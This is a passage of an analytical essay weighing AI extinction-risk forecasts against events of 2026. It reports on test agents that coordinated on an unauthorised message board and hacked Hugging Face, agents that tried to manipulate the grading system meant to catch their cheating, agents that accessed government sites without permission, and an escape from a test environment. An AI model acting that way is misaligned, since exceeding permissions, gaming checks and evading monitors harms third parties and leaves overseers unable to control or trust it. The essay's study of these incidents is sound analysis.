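The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Amodei's forecast, which covered the period up to July 2026, was about what AI could make possible, so the lack of any publicly recorded attack of the kind he described doesn't refute it. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on a test of practical virology problems on which expert virologists averaged 22%, and both OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their protections against biological misuse that year. But answering questions is easier than growing a virus, and nobody has shown that AI can supply all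 the missing steps.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well they could exploit software flaws. It meant each one to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, according to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

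OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls the attack a coordinated hack that lasted several days. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, discussed the agents' aims in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). After finding the answers to their test, the agents turned to understanding and manipulating the system that would mark them and might catch them cheating. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the security footage to swap it.

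The researchers investigating the incident had only six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. They didn't think that agent had deceived them but could not confirm this. They mostly studied one week in July, although OpenAI had noticed agents behaving unexpectedly as early as May. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had also disclosed similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

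LeCun had argued that a machine would not seek power unless its designers gave it that drive. As far as anyone has reported, nobody gave these agents such a drive. They still sought information, access and each other's help because those things helped them get a good score, roughly as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But their goal stayed narrow. Cotra describes agents obsessed with a marking system, and nothing in her account suggests that they wanted to harm people.

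The agents' behavior counts against the view that AI models are ordinary tools, because an ordinary tool does not break into other places to finish a job. This is true even though, as a defender of that view could say, the agents were probably only chasing the score that training had taught them to chase.

### OpenAI's training pauses

No leading company stopped training in 2023, when the pause letter asked for a six-month halt, but OpenAI stopped twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. A month later, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported the second pause. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*,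 this pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

The pauses are evidence against the common claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop. They are also evidence against another common claim, that companies' warnings are only advertising, because leaving a training programme idle is expensive. But the first pause was due to last two weeks and covered only some training, and OpenAI dates the second from 20 September to 1 October, so together they came to less than four weeks.

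LeCun expected engineers to correct faults as they went along. OpenAI did correct some, but only after its agents had broken into somebody else's computers. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Whether the retreat went as forecast

Anthropic's eighteen months ended at the end of April 2026, about three weeks after it announced Mythos. Within weeks the White House had cancelled and then rewritten its order on testing, so Anthropic was right to predict a scramble. It was wrong about the kind of rules that would follow, because it had feared heavy-handed regulation and the order made cooperation voluntary. Anthropic had also built the model that caused the alarm, so its prediction was partly about its own behaviour.

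American models did improve quickly after Trump revoked Biden's order, but the order had not limited what companies could train, so its removal is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The American lead has not clearly grown either. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* summarises an AI Security Institute analysis, which found that downloadable models trailed closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten. This gap is a rough measure of the American lead, because the strongest downloadable models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. However, it covers only one skill, and Chinese companies may have closed models that do better than their downloadable ones.

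### From failures of control to extinction

In 2023 there was little evidence that AI systems had any disposition to take control, and only weak evidence that they had the ability. There is now some evidence related to each, but from different settings. In the Zero Energy test, the institute told the models to attack and removed their safeguards. The Hugging Face agents attacked on their own initiative but made little effort to hide from people, who found out what they had done.

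No test or incident up to December 2026 has shown a system that could hold out against everyone trying to stop it, or that had the means to kill the whole population. The evidence therefore bears on the earlier steps of the argument much more than on the last one. For the loss-of-control route, the relation is

chance of extinction = chance of losing control × chance that losing control leads to extinction

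Suppose two people in 2023 both put the chance of losing control of AI at 5%. One thought that losing control would carry a 10% chance of extinction, for an overall risk of 0.5%. The other put that chance at 0.1%, for an overall risk of 0.005%. If the events of 2026 persuade both to raise the chance of losing control to 15%, their overall estimates triple to 1.5% and 0.015% but still differ by a factor of a hundred.

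### The sceptics' case at the end of 2026

The best-informed sceptics no longer base their case on AI progress levelling off. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast it transforms society. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a faster way to run them. In their view, the company heads who promise a century of progress in a few years and the critics who want to slow AI down both wrongly treat superintelligence as if nothing could get in its way.

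They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This matters because many forecasts of sudden, uncontrollable progress assume that AI will soon do AI research itself. Narayan, the British minister, said in December that "AI is improving AI". He and the reviewers can both be right if AI is already doing the parts of research whose results a computer can check.

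The Zero Energy result is compatible with this view, since a hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. The argument about slow institutions is less reassuring. A hospital might take ten years to adopt a useful system, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them. Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this. They want society to become much better at withstanding AI's dangers, which they consider the most neglected defence.

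Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that scenarios of gradual loss of control show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people usually resist. OpenAI's pauses and the bills now before Congress are early signs of such resistance, though nobody knows whether it will be enough. Jedlička also sees a danger in the reaction itself, because the expectation of superintelligence could cause serious conflict before any such system exists, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

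Other critics object to the source of the warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball regards extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, argue that the public funds and fuels AI, and should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn about their own technology. Their demand still applies if the danger is real, and is if anything more urgent.

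### Estimates from inside the companies

Other researchers shared the concern of Evan Hubinger, who put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* collects the responses to Jacob Coxon's resignation. Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% risk of extinction was not an unreasonable estimate. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's AI institute, thought rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that most people could die. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

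These people have seen models and incidents that outsiders have not, so their views carry some weight. But many safety researchers chose their jobs because they already took the danger seriously, so their agreement partly reflects who applied. Marks's observation has a similar explanation, since the longest-serving staff joined when few others believed powerful AI was near. And 10% looks like a round number for "far too likely", as 5% did in the earlier surveys.

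Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, so there is more reason than usual to think he was sincere. But he offered little that anyone could check. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had produced no documents, named no dangerous project and proposed no law.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". He thought the free market, industry cooperation and contact with government could limit the harm, but these possible remedies don't show that a loss of control is unlikely. Michael was also not neutral, because the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court over the military use of its models. Gary Marcus objected more specifically that he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill every human being, though he considered cyberattacks and disinformation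 serious risks.

### What would separate the two sides by 2030

Cotra, one of the worried researchers, said at the end of the summer that agents would be far more capable in six months and that, if their motives had not changed, they would "try their hardest" to find holes in companies' security. That prediction can be checked in early 2027. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the systems of the next few years to drive more and more of their own development.

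Sceptics expect slower and more uneven change. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) thought AI might match the internet in economic importance and still fail at some routine tasks until at least 2029, which would make it unsuitable for work where mistakes can't be tolerated. Members of both camps wrote that essay together, so failures at everyday work would not alone show that the worried side was wrong.

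Open-ended research is a better test of the two views. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with improved models. If reviewers start accepting the agents' papers in 2027 or 2028, the sceptics will lose their main reason to doubt that AI can take over AI research. If reviewers keep rejecting the papers while hacking scores climb, the worried should become less confident that progress in checkable tasks will carry over to everything else. In December 2024, Marcus made a bet on a similar question with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Marcus wins unless AI can do at least eight of ten demanding tasks, such as making a Nobel-quality discovery, by the end of 2027.

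The two sides also disagree about whether companies can train misbehaviour away. Someone who agrees with LeCun should expect fewer unauthorised actions per agent as engineers learn from each incident. Cotra calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle". Counting incidents will settle this only if outsiders can inspect the records, because the count could fall either because agents had stopped misbehaving or because they had become better at hiding it.

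It would be harder to explain away a system that kept running outside its developer's control for weeks while people tried to shut it down. In an earlier project, 22 experts and forecasters with opposing views searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave a 9% chance.

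Humanity's survival until the end of 2030 would be very little evidence of which side was right. If the risk of extinction is 10% over a decade and the same every year, the chance of surviving the next four years is about 96%. Someone who accepts the 10% estimate should still expect humanity to survive into 2031, just as Marcus does.
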